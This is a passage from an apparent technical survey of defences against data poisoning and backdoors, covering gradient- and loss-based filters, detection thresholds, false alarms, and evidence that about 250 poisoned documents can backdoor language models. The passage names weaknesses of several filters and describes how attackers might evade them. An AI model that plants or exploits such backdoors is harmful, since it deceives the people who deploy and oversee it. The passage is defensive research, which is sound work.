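Telltale discards every epoch before convergence and BaDLoss records 30 epochs, so neither can run as designed when fine-tuning lasts only a few epochs. Over three epochs, a sample's forgetting count can only be zero or one. The closest evidence comes from text classifiers, such as SEEP's tests on BERT after three epochs of fine-tuning, but those models choose from a fixed list of labels. Applying the low-loss rule, the arithmetic of class means or EPIC's search for isolated gradients to models that write free text is an extrapolation.

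Influence estimates need only a few checkpoints, and researchers have tested them on generative models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models? (2024)* found that these estimates detected poisoned instructions well when all the samples had the same trigger, but much less accurately when there were several. Comparing the model's internal representations of the samples worked better.

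A defender can also test each training step. *PoTS (2025)* proposes this for auditors who suspect the person training the model, and compares each update with the previous checkpoint. In most of the models studied, it could detect an attack once about 10% of the samples in a step were poisoned. That is a high share for an attacker who controls only the data. If 250 poisoned samples are mixed at random with 100,000 clean ones, a batch of 32 contains 0.08 poisoned samples on average, and would almost never contain the four or more needed to reach 10%.

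### Grouping without classes

When an attack affects only one task, a defender can group samples by task instead of by class. *PoisonForge (2026)* describes an attacker who adds instruction-response pairs so that the model mentions chosen names or products in one kind of task and behaves normally in others. The attack has no trigger, and all the poisoned samples belong to the target task. Grouping by source could help if one contractor supplied the poisoned samples, but none of the studies in this section tested this grouping.

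A third option is to group samples by the behaviour they encourage. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) collect examples of unsafe responses and score each training sample by how closely its gradient aligns with the gradients of those examples. They backpropagate through only the last four blocks and compress the resulting gradients, which let them process 939,343 fine-tuning samples in about an hour on eight GPUs. Removing the 20% of samples with the highest scores reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22%.

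They also tested whether the score could separate 6,000 examples of insecure code from 6,000 similar examples of secure code. The AUC, which is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model, where 0.5 is chance. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a defender who accepted a 1% false positive rate would detect about 22% of the insecure examples with the Mistral model and 2.5% with the Qwen model. The method was designed to find data that erodes safety, not hidden poison, and a defender must know which behaviour to look for.

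### GraCeFul, step by step

GraCeFul, the filter of Wu and colleagues, doesn't require knowing the behaviour. It uses each sample's gradient at the output layer, before fine-tuning begins. For a response of $T$ tokens, this gradient is a sum of the output errors described earlier:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\, h_t^\top$$

Here $p_t$ holds the predicted probabilities of all tokens, $e_{y_t}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest, and $h_t$ is the vector that enters the layer. For Llama-2-7B, $G$ has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. The filter then works as follows:

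1. Compute $G$ for every training sample.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of waves, and keep the slowest eighth in each direction. This leaves 1/64 of the numbers.
3. Reduce these to 32 numbers per sample with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the samples vary most.
4. Split the samples into two clusters by the angles between their vectors.
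5. Discard the smaller cluster and fine-tune on the rest.

Wu and colleagues argue that networks learn backdoors mainly through low frequencies. But neighbouring rows of $G$ belong to tokens with neighbouring index numbers, and these tokens need not have related meanings, so a low frequency has no obvious interpretation here. A simpler explanation is that the poisoned responses share text. In every attack tested, the attacker followed the correct answer with the same invitation to click a malicious link. The pretrained model assigns this phrase a low probability, so all the poisoned samples produce large errors on the same tokens. A search for repeated phrases might also have found the poisoned samples.

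Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each sample separately instead of clustering. They compute the 16 largest singular values of part of $G$, which measure its strength in different directions, and scale them to sum to 1. If the results are $s_1, \dots, s_{16}$, the score is

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} s_j \log s_j$$

A score near 0 means that one direction dominates, and a score near 1 means that all 16 are about equally strong. GradSentry removes samples that score above a threshold. If there is a gap between the low and high scores, it places the threshold there.

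Both teams fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for three epochs on 3,401 to 5,000 question-answer pairs, 10% of them poisoned. The false positive rates for the poisoned datasets are calculated from the published recall and F1 scores. The last column shows the share of an entirely clean dataset that each filter removed in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

| Dataset | Filter | Detection rate | False positives, poisoned data | Removed from clean data |
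|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | GraCeFul | 87–89% | 0% | 47.5% |
| WebQA | GradSentry | 100% | 8–10% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | GraCeFul | 100% | 0% | 4.3% |
| FreebaseQA | GradSentry | 100% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| NQ | GraCeFul | 98–100% | 0% | 8.3% |
| NQ | GradSentry | 100% | 0.5–0.6% | 0.6% |
| CoQA | GraCeFul | 99.6–100% | 0% | 22.4% |
| CoQA | GradSentry | 100% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

Each filter reduced the attack success rate to 0% in its developers' own tests. An older method, CUBE, clusters internal representations after training on the poisoned data. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it also found all the poison but flagged 10% to 66% of the clean samples. GraCeFul had perfect precision on poisoned datasets, but it always forms two clusters and discards one, so it removes clean samples from a dataset that has no poison. It also removes the wrong cluster if most of the data is poisoned.

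GradSentry may be detecting long answers. If the loss covers only the answer, as is usual in fine-tuning, an answer of $T$ tokens gives $G$ at most $T$ directions, so its score can't exceed $\log T / \log 16$. The best threshold was about 0.75 on three of the datasets, and an answer needs more than eight tokens to exceed that. Trivia answers are often shorter, while the malicious phrase adds about a dozen tokens. Zhao and colleagues instead attribute the high scores to poisoned samples having to both preserve the task and teach the trigger. GradSentry still found all the poison when they tested an attacker who knew about the filter, but that attacker kept the long phrase. An attacker who taught a short wrong answer might escape detection, and a dataset with long clean answers might cause many false alarms.

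### Influence and unlearning in text summarisation

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) studied attacks that use no trigger or fixed phrase. The attacker leaves the documents unchanged but alters some of their summaries by reversing the sentiment, adding toxic language, changing a fact, or introducing social bias. The experiments covered nine models, from T5-Small to the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, and six datasets of news, encyclopedia and scientific texts. The main detection results are for 5,000 to 30,000 fine-tuning samples, 10% of them poisoned.

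The defender first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, then estimates how much each sample influences the loss on 1,000 clean validation documents:

$$I_i = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i$$

Without $H$, this would be the inner product of gradients described in the previous section. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss and corrects for its curvature. Inverting $H$ exactly is impractical, so Thota and Nilizadeh approximate the inverse. They keep the 20% of samples with the largest influence, positive or negative, and flag those that fail a check for one of the four kinds of manipulation.

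Between 71% and 86% of the poisoned samples were in that top 20%, depending on the model and attack. Influence alone therefore gives a precision of 36% to 43%. After the checks, precision is reported as 86% to 96% and recall as 84% to 94%. The recall figures can't be detection rates for the whole procedure, because the checks can't flag a poisoned sample that the first stage dropped. For sentiment attacks on BART-Large, for example, the first stage kept 86% of the poisoned samples, but the reported recall is 93%. If recall counts only the poisoned samples that reached the second stage, the overall detection rate is 60% to 80%. The false positive rate is about 0.4% to 1.5%, whether recall counts all the poisoned samples or only those that reached the second stage.

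The checks were designed for the same four attacks, so the results don't show how the method would handle an unexpected one. Influence may work better here than in Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments, where networks had learned the poison so well that its gradients almost vanished. After brief fine-tuning, poisoned samples probably still have sizeable gradients.

To repair the model, the defender takes up to 50 small steps that increase the loss on the flagged samples. Thota and Nilizadeh count a poisoned sample as recovered if the model no longer shows the attacker's behaviour on held-out documents. Depending on the model, recovery averaged 83% to 86% over poisoning rates of 5% to 20%. ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with reference summaries, fell by at most 0.005.

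Retraining without the flagged samples achieved 100% recovery at a poisoning rate of 10%. For the smaller models, unlearning took 14 minutes and retraining took 18, and both also need the 14-minute influence calculation, so unlearning saves little time. It saves much more time for larger models, where an unlearning run took about 8 minutes and retraining took several hours.

Thota and Nilizadeh also tested an attacker who spread the poison evenly over samples of high, medium and low influence. Recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, which is still surprisingly high for a method that examines only the top 20%.

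### How many poisoned samples a backdoor needs

The filters above were tested on datasets with hundreds or thousands of poisoned samples, usually 10% of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran three sets of experiments to test whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of samples.

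The largest experiments involved pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens, in proportion to their size. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

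They next resumed pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, although the attack needed more of them when each batch contained many. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

In the third set of experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned for one epoch to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger and refuse the rest. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the number of poisoned samples needed for the attack to succeed, and similar tests on GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar results. These experiments did not compare a range of model sizes, so the evidence that the number stays nearly constant across sizes comes from pretraining.

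Nor is 250 a general minimum. Two other fine-tuning studies also found that the number matters more than the share, but their numbers differ widely:

| Study | Backdoor | Poisoned samples needed | Size of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The 'Sure' Trap (2025)* | answers "Sure" to harmful requests | about 50 | 1,000–10,000 samples in total |
| *SilentCall (2026)* | makes a hidden tool call | none worked below 750; common from about 1,000 | 795–3,181 clean samples |

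In the *SilentCall* experiments, the attack needed at least 750 poisoned samples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Souly and colleagues suggest that more complex behaviours may need more samples. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training.

### What a fixed number means for thresholds

If the number of poisoned samples stays the same while the dataset grows, the poisoning rate falls, and so does the precision of any filter with a constant false positive rate. The table assumes 250 poisoned samples, a filter that detects all of them, and a false positive rate of 1%.

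| Clean samples | Poisoning rate | Clean samples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 10 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 100 | 71% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 1,000 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 10,000 | 2.4% |

To keep precision at 50%, the filter can flag no more clean samples than there are poisoned ones, so its false positive rate must fall proportionally as the dataset grows. A rule that always removes 1% or 20% of the data discards more clean samples as the dataset grows, and a rule that raises an alarm only above a 1% poisoning rate would miss the last two cases. GradSentry's tests went no lower than a 1% poisoning rate, so they don't cover those cases.

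Detecting poisoning is even harder in pretraining. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones in the study by Souly and colleagues, the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model would contain about 155 million documents. Even with a false positive rate of 0.01%, a detector would flag about 15,500 clean documents while searching for 250 poisoned ones.

Grouping samples by task can raise the poisoned share again. If all 250 poisoned samples belong to a task with 5,000 clean samples, they make up 4.8% of that group, however large the rest of the dataset is. Grouping doesn't help against a trigger that works on any request, because the attacker can spread the poisoned samples over every task.

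## False alarms, thresholds and confirming an alarm

A detector gives the defender a list of flagged samples or the name of a suspicious class. Before deleting data or accusing a contributor, the defender has to judge how likely the alarm is to be false. Published detection and false positive rates aren't enough for this, because that likelihood also depends on how much poison the data contains.

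### From rates to counts

Let $r$ be the poisoning rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate. Among the flagged samples, the ratio of poisoned to clean ones is

$$\frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{d}{f}$$

The table applies this to 50,000 training samples, using rates Gao and colleagues reported for Telltale, which clusters loss trajectories from late in training.

| Case | Poisoned | Detection rate | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
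|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 500 | 99.90% | 0.17% | about 500 | 84 | 86% |
| Narcissus | 25 | 95.52% | 0.61% | 24 | 305 | 7% |
| No poison, same rate as Narcissus | 0 | – | 0.61% | 0 | 305 | 0% |
| No poison, measured rate | 0 | – | 1.24% | 0 | 620 | 0% |

Both Narcissus rates come from the same test. The third row is calculated as if the false positive rate were the same on clean data, but Telltale flagged about twice as many images when Gao and colleagues ran it on clean CIFAR-10.

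Precision is low for Narcissus mostly because so few images are poisoned. The ratio $d/f$ is less than four times as high for BadNets (588) as for Narcissus (157), while the poisoning rate is 20 times as high. If Telltale had kept its BadNets rates with only 25 poisoned images, it would have flagged 25 poisoned and 85 clean images, for a precision of 23%.

Real attacks on large datasets probably use low poisoning rates. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a dataset would cost an attacker about $10, while 0.1% would cost $10,000. Detection rates tend to fall when poison is rare. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) notes this about detectors that examine finished models, and adds that the original papers on those detectors used much higher poisoning rates.

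A detector's false positive rate also varies with the attack. *RPP* (2026) tested Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which isolates samples with a low early loss, against ten attacks on balanced data. The false positive rate ranged from 1.7% to 10.3%, or 850 to 5,150 false flags per 50,000 clean samples. Against Narcissus, ABL flagged 1.8% of the poisoned samples and 2.8% of the clean ones, so flagging samples at random would have done better.

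### The cost of a fixed rejection share

BaDLoss scores each sample by how far its loss trajectory lies from those of clean probes, and always rejects the 40% with the highest scores. If a method rejects a share $R$ of the data, it discards at least

$$\frac{R - r}{1 - r}$$

of the clean samples, even if it finds all the poison. In the CIFAR-10 test with seven attacks at once, about 8% of the images were poisoned, which is 4,000 out of 50,000. BaDLoss rejected 20,000 images, so at least 16,000 of the 46,000 clean ones had to go, or 34.8%. If it had found no poison at all, it would have discarded 43.5% of them. The cost in clean data therefore hardly depends on how well the method works. On an unpoisoned dataset it is 40%.

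In that test, Alex and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy from 91.8% to 88.4%. With one attack at a time, accuracy fell by almost seven points on average, although BaDLoss discarded at most a few thousand more clean images. Those extra discards seem too few to explain a drop twice as large, so some of the larger drop may be variation between runs.

Filters probably don't reject clean samples evenly across classes. Alex and colleagues warn that BaDLoss may reject more samples from minority classes, whose trajectories are less stable because the network has fewer samples to learn from. They don't report rejections by class. In the version of the GTSRB traffic sign dataset that Gao and colleagues used, the smallest class had 250 images and the largest 2,250. If a filter rejected 80% of a 250-image class, only 50 images would remain, but the overall rejection rate would barely rise. A defender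 should count the rejected samples in each class before retraining.

Rejecting the same share of every class would protect rare classes, but it can leave poisoned images in the training set. In the heavier backdoor setting described earlier, the target label covered 5,000 poisoned and 4,500 clean images. Rejecting 40% of that class removes 3,800 images, so at least 1,200 poisoned ones would remain.

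### Testing many classes at once

A defender who watches class averages has a similar problem. Suppose each of ten classes has a 5% chance of raising an alarm on clean data. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 40\%$$

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Testing each of the ten classes at 0.5% keeps the overall rate at or below 5%. This holds even if the tests are dependent, as they usually are because all classes share the same network.

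The corrected threshold depends on how well the defender knows the run-to-run spread. If class means vary normally between clean runs, a class has to move by this many spreads, in either direction, to pass the 0.5% test:

| Source of the spread | Threshold in spreads |
|---|---|
| known exactly | 2.8 |
| estimated from 19 clean runs | 3.3 |
| estimated from 5 clean runs | 6.1 |

In the earlier example, 500 relabelled images moved the class mean by 4.5 spreads. A defender with 19 clean runs would detect that shift, but one with five would miss it.

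Checking every epoch makes the correction much stricter, since ten classes over 200 epochs give 2,000 tests. Bonferroni is wasteful here because a class that looks odd at one epoch usually looks odd at the next. Ranking whole runs avoids this:

1. Pool the suspect run with 19 clean runs that used the same settings.
2. For every class and epoch, compute the mean and spread of the loss over all 20 runs.
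3. For each run, record its largest deviation from the mean, in spreads, over all classes and epochs.
4. Raise an alarm if the suspect run has the largest value of the 20.

If the suspect run is also clean, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 runs, so the false alarm rate is 5%. This holds for any number of classes and epochs, and it doesn't require normally distributed losses. The drawback is the computation needed for 19 extra runs, although these can be shortened if the defender examines only the early epochs.

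When few datasets are poisoned, even a 5% false alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose one dataset in 100 is poisoned, and the test raises an alarm on 95% of poisoned datasets and 5% of clean ones. Testing 10,000 datasets would then produce 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of the alarms would be real. Nobody knows what share of datasets is poisoned, but it is likely to be small.

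### Innocent causes

Many false flags fall on samples that are difficult to classify. In two experiments by Gao and colleagues, Telltale flagged 104 and 113 clean images. The trained network misclassified about 59% of these images, and Gao and colleagues describe such samples as similar to noise. The other 41% need another explanation, and alarms about whole classes have further innocent causes.

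Rare classes have noisy average losses. If losses within a class have a standard deviation of 0.5, replacing its samples with new ones from the same source typically shifts the mean by about 0.007 for a class of 5,000 and 0.037 for a class of 182. Retraining with new seeds doesn't reveal this variation, because the samples stay the same. A useful check is to cut a common class down to the size of the rare one and retrain. If the common class's curve becomes just as erratic, rarity alone can explain the rare class's curve. A class that is both rare and new remains hard to judge, since it has no history to compare with.

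A naturally hard class will also have been hard in earlier runs, so the defender should look for a change from those runs. Natural confusion also tends to go both ways, with cats mistaken for dogs and dogs for cats, whereas relabelling trucks as cars mainly increases the number of trucks mistaken for cars. This check is weak when an attacker picks two classes that already look alike. In the federated experiments described earlier, the network classified 15.6% of dogs as cats without any attack, so a small attack that relabels dogs as cats could look like a slightly worse run.

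An ordinary label error affects the network in the same way as a deliberately flipped label. Careless errors are usually scattered, however. Ten classes have 90 possible combinations of true class and wrong label, so 500 random errors would put an average of five or six samples in each, while an attacker might put all 500 in one. Systematic errors are harder to distinguish from an attack. If an annotator misunderstands the instructions and labels every van as a car, the training set is the same as if someone had done so deliberately, so training dynamics can't separate the two cases. The defender needs to correct the labels either way.

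When a class contains near-duplicates, the network sees almost the same image several times per epoch and learns it quickly, much like a backdoor sample. Copies also have similar loss trajectories, so they may form their own cluster. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested a detector that clusters the network's internal activations. On clean CIFAR-10, three of five seeds produced no flags, but the other two flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images. Tamang suggests near-duplicates or visual subgroups within a class as possible causes, but didn't test either. A defender can search for near-copies, keep one of each and retrain. If the remaining copy then has an ordinary trajectory, repetition caused the alarm. But an attacker can also insert copies, for instance to evade EPIC, so finding duplicates doesn't rule out poisoning.

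A new data supplier may use a different camera, file format or writing style, which can split a class into two populations. The best evidence for this comes from *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which tested a filter for image-text data that doesn't use training dynamics. On data without poison, the filter removed 5% to 10% of the samples when all the data came from one source, but 20% when sources were mixed. To check for this cause, the defender can compare samples from the same supplier with one another. A new camera should affect every class the supplier contributed to, while a targeted attack should affect one or two.

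That comparison fails if the supplier provides only one class. Suppose all the truck photographs come from a company that puts its logo in the corner. The network may learn that the logo means "truck", and anyone could then make it misclassify a photograph of a car by adding the logo. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call such shortcuts "natural" trojans in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a research programme by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. They found that models often develop these shortcuts without an attacker, which makes it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one. Pasting the logo onto other images shows whether the shortcut exists, but only the history of the data can help to establish whether someone planted it.

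### Choosing a threshold

Repeated runs on clean data show how many false flags a threshold produces. One run isn't enough. In Tamang's results, three seeds produced no flags, and a defender who had used only one of them would have concluded that the detector never raises false alarms, and would then have taken 1,500 flags as strong evidence of an attack. If possible, the clean runs should also use different batches of clean data, since changing only the seed doesn't show how much the data vary.

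A probe set lets the defender estimate the false positive rate within the suspect run, but the estimate is rough if the set is small. If a detector flags none of 250 clean probes, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence), or 600 false flags among 50,000 samples. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the defender would need about 3,000 probes with no flags. The probes must also be typical of the dataset. People who assemble a clean set may prefer clear, easy images, which make the false positive rate look lower than it is. If the detector uses the probes as its reference, as BaDLoss does, the defender needs a second set to estimate the rate.

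Neither method shows how much poison a threshold would miss. To estimate this, the defender can plant test samples by relabeling 50 trucks as cars in a copy of the training set. They then train a throwaway model on the copy and count how many of the 50 the detector flags at each threshold. This is harmless as long as they delete that model and train the final one without the planted samples. If the detector flags 48 of the 50 at a given threshold, the estimated detection rate is 96%, with a 95% confidence interval from 86% to over 99%.

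Planted samples can also test a method that names the affected class, provided the defender draws the class at random. *DyePack* (2025) uses this principle to find language models that were trained on a benchmark's test questions. It plants backdoors with randomly drawn targets in the test set. A model that was not trained on the test set can match the targets only by chance, so the false positive rate of any threshold can be computed. Similarly, if a defender plants poison in a randomly chosen class in each of five runs, a method that guesses among ten classes has only a 0.9% chance of naming the right one three or more times.

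The result applies only to attacks like the planted one, at a similar poisoning rate. Tamang's detector splits each class into two clusters and, to prevent false alarms in clean classes, flags the smaller one only if it holds at most 35% of the class. When 5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, a third of the target class was poison, and the detector found 96% of it. At 10%, half of the target class was poison, and the detector flagged nothing in any of five runs, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. The limit is probably the reason, but Tamang didn't inspect the clusters. TraceGuard had the opposite problem with one attack, missing the poison at all four tested rates below 5%. A defender should therefore plant samples at several rates.

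Requiring two detectors to agree also reduces false alarms, but it can leave many poisoned images undetected. In one of Tamang's runs on chest X-rays, clustering alone found all 235 poisoned images with no false alarms. Requiring a second detector to agree reduced the number found to 145.

*Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) argues that missing a poisoned image can do far more harm than flagging a few additional clean ones. This supports a loose threshold at the 5% to 15% poisoning rates used in its experiments, but the case is weaker when fewer images are poisoned. In a dataset of 50,000 images, a false positive rate of 1% flags 475 clean images if 2,500 are poisoned, and about 500 if only 25 are poisoned, which is 20 for every poisoned image. A sensible compromise is to use two thresholds, a loose one for samples that a person will inspect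 and a strict one for samples that the program deletes automatically.

### Inspecting the flagged samples

At ten seconds per image, a person can inspect the 329 images that Telltale flagged in the Narcissus case in under an hour. The 20,000 images that BaDLoss rejects would take about 56 hours, so the defender would have to inspect a random sample. Mixing in unflagged images of the same classes, without telling the inspector which are which, helps because people who expect to find problems often see them where there are none. The inspector should look for wrong labels and for features that the flagged images share. A clean-label attack with barely visible changes may still escape notice.

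Comparing the label counts with those from clean runs, as described earlier, can help with such attacks. If the 305 false flags in the Narcissus case were spread evenly over ten classes, each non-target label would appear about 30 times and the target label about 54 times.

Next, the defender can trace where the flagged samples came from, using records of who supplied each sample, when it arrived and who labelled it. Suppose one of 50 contributors supplied 2% of a class but 8 of the 54 flagged samples in it. Chance would produce about one. The probability of eight or more is around 1 in 85,000, and it stays below 1 in 1,000 after correcting for testing all 50 contributors. The contributor's data therefore probably differ from the rest, but the reason may be an unusual camera or a speciality in difficult images. Gao and colleagues warn that false alarms can lead a company to brand honest contributors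 as malicious, and Li and colleagues say that removal by their filter does not prove malicious intent. An attacker can also spread the poison over many accounts, so the data may still be poisoned even if the flagged samples are spread evenly across contributors.

### Retraining with a control

The most informative check is whether the flagged samples caused the problem. Retraining without them isn't enough by itself. If the defender removes 500 samples labelled "car", the network sees fewer cars and will probably classify fewer trucks as cars, even if all 500 labels were correct. The defender therefore needs a control:

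1. Train several models without the flagged samples.
2. Train equally many models without a random selection of unflagged samples, with the same number from each class as in the flagged set. Draw a new selection for each model.
3. Compare the errors of the two groups class by class, on test data with verified labels. Count the errors in the suspected direction separately, such as trucks classified as cars.

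Three models per group are enough if the defender has named the suspected class and direction in advance. If removing the flagged samples made no difference, the chance that all three models trained without them would beat all three controls is 1 in 20. With five models per group, the chance is 1 in 252, or 0.4%, which also meets the corrected threshold for ten classes. For a rare class, the size of the test set may be a bigger limitation than the number of models. The vehicle-sound experiment seems to have had only 39 test trucks, so one truck changes the error rate by 2.6 points.

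Removing random samples is an imperfect control because false flags fall mostly on difficult samples, and removing those may change the errors more than removing typical ones. A second control that removes the unflagged samples with the highest loss would show whether difficulty explains the result.

In the TraceGuard experiments, a backdoor attack called BadCLIP++ had a success rate of 4.2% after retraining without the flagged samples, averaged over three seeds. The rate stayed above 87% when Li and colleagues instead removed equally many samples at random or by ordinary quality measures. They could measure attack success because they knew the trigger. A defender who doesn't know it can measure only performance on clean inputs, which can rise or fall when the flagged samples are removed. For another backdoor, clean performance rose from 39.5% to 50.3% without the flagged samples and stayed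 at 39.8% with random removal, a difference a defender would have noticed. For BadCLIP++, it fell from about 98% to 94.5% even though the backdoor was almost gone.

For backdoors with wrong labels, the defender can test the alarm by running the retrained models on the removed samples. The models weren't trained on these samples, so they can't have memorised the labels. If the flagged "cars" are relabelled trucks, the models should classify most of them as trucks. They should classify most of the randomly removed cars as cars, and difficult cars as a mixture of classes. This test doesn't work for clean-label attacks, because the labels are correct. If the attack had a single target input and the defender knows which one, they can check whether the retrained models now classify it correctly while the control models still misclassify it.

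If retraining changes nothing, the alarm may have been false, or the detector may have missed too much of the poison. TraceGuard found 91% of the samples poisoned by the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but after Li and colleagues removed only those, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 1.6% when they removed all the poison. The retrained models and the controls would then behave alike, and the defender could wrongly conclude that the flagged samples were harmless.

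## Comparison with data inspection and robust training

Data inspection and robust training defend against poisoning without recording how samples behave during training. Data inspection examines the samples, usually through the internal representations that a network computes from them. Robust training leaves the poison in the dataset and changes the training procedure so that the poison does less harm. Some of these methods need the same trained network as a loss-trajectory detector, so a defender who has already logged the losses can often add one with little extra work.

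### Two groups inside one class

Spectral Signatures and activation clustering both start from a network trained on the suspect data. For all samples with one label, they collect the activations $h$ of a hidden layer, usually the last. Suppose that a share $q$ of the class is poisoned, that the average activation of the poisoned samples differs from the clean average by a vector $\Delta$, and that both parts scatter with the same covariance $W$. The covariance of the whole class is then

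$$\Sigma = W + q(1-q)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

This is the earlier formula for the variance of a class's losses, with vectors in place of single numbers. Spectral Signatures finds the direction $v$ in which the activations vary most and scores each sample by its squared distance from the class mean $\bar h$ along that direction:

$$s_i = \big(v^\top (h_i - \bar h)\big)^2$$

If $v$ points along $\Delta$, the poisoned samples lie on average $(1-q)\|\Delta\|$ from the mean, and the clean ones lie $q\|\Delta\|$ from it. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, the squared distance is 100 times as large for the poisoned group. If more than half of the class is poisoned, the clean samples get the higher scores.

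Very small shares of poison are also a problem, because $v$ points along $\Delta$ only if the poison adds more variance than the class already has in its most variable direction. The distance between the two groups must be at least 3.5 times the class's standard deviation in that direction for 500 images among 5,500, and about 14 times for 25 images among 5,000. The method also doesn't show how many samples to remove. According to Gao and colleagues, the defender has to know the poisoning rate to set the threshold.

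Activation clustering divides each class into two clusters and then tests whether they are distinct. One criterion is the silhouette score, which compares a sample's average distance to the other samples in its own cluster with its average distance to those in the other cluster. If the clusters are well separated, the defender discards the smaller one, but when most of the class is poisoned, this removes the clean samples and keeps the poisoned ones.

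SCAn and Beatrix refine this idea. SCAn splits each representation into a part that identifies the class and a variation, such as a smile in face photographs, that it assumes is similar across classes. It flags a class if its images fit two identities. This works on partial backdoors but fails when the trigger varies between images. Beatrix compares correlations between features instead of averages, so it can distinguish groups that have the same mean. However, Gao and colleagues list it as ineffective against optimised clean-label triggers such as Narcissus.

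### Confusion Training and ASSET

A defender can also train a network solely to separate poisoned from clean samples. Confusion Training mixes the suspect data with a small clean set that carries random labels. These labels disrupt what the network would learn from ordinary images, so it can't fit the clean part of the suspect data. It can still learn the link between a trigger and the target class, because the small clean set contains no triggers. The defender then flags the suspect samples whose labels the network still predicts.

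ASSET first lowers the loss on a clean set, then raises the same loss on the full suspect dataset. The two steps roughly cancel out for clean samples, while poisoned samples are affected mainly by the second step and end with a high loss.

Confusion Training and ASSET use the loss or the predictions of a network during training, as the detectors in earlier sections do. Those detectors record an ordinary training run, whereas these two methods produce a network that nobody would deploy. A defender therefore has to run extra training and needs samples that are actually clean.

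### Comparing samples with verified ones

It is hard to ensure by inspection that a probe set is clean. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose content the attacker had altered but whose labels were correct. If a defender drew BaDLoss's 250 probes at random from a dataset with 1% of such poison, the set would contain 2.5 poisoned images on average, and inspection would miss about two of them. In the same study, one poisoned image among 100 reference images made a detector based on image frequencies perform worse than random guessing. BaDLoss is probably less sensitive to a single poisoned image, since it compares each sample with 50 probes.

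SAGE, the detector that Han and colleagues propose, makes use of the poisoned samples that an inspection does find. It needs a small verified set that contains both kinds:

1. Train a feature extractor on a separate dataset (CIFAR-100 in the experiments) so that images of the same class get similar feature vectors.
2. Compute the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between the features of every suspect sample $i$ and every verified sample $j$.
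3. Score the suspect sample by a weighted vote:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau c_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau c_{ij}}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 if verified sample $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the nearest samples dominate. In an invented example with $\tau = 10$, one verified poisoned image and two verified clean ones, a suspect with similarities of 0.9 to the poisoned image and 0.7 and 0.5 to the clean ones scores 0.87. Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.7 lowers the score to 0.12. SAGE fits no weights to the verified set, so it can't overfit to a few dozen images as an ordinary classifier would.

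On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in each test of three clean-label attacks on a single target input. It discarded less than 2% of the data, so it flagged at most about 1% of the clean images. After this filtering, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. In the same experiments, EPIC found only 12% of the poison from gradient matching. SAGE also suppressed four clean-label backdoors. Only one other defense reduced their success much further, and it discarded so much data that accuracy fell below 50%.

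This comparison favours SAGE, because its defender starts with confirmed poison and EPIC's doesn't. Finding that poison may be the hardest part. If 1% of the data is poisoned and inspectors recognise 14% of it, they have to examine about 3,600 images to confirm five poisoned ones. Investigating a known misclassification could find them faster, for instance with the influence scores described earlier. Han and colleagues found that spreading the verified clean samples evenly over the classes matters more than how many there are. The feature extractor may not work as well on sounds or medical scans, since CIFAR-100 and the datasets under attack contain similar photographs.

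### Agreement between several features

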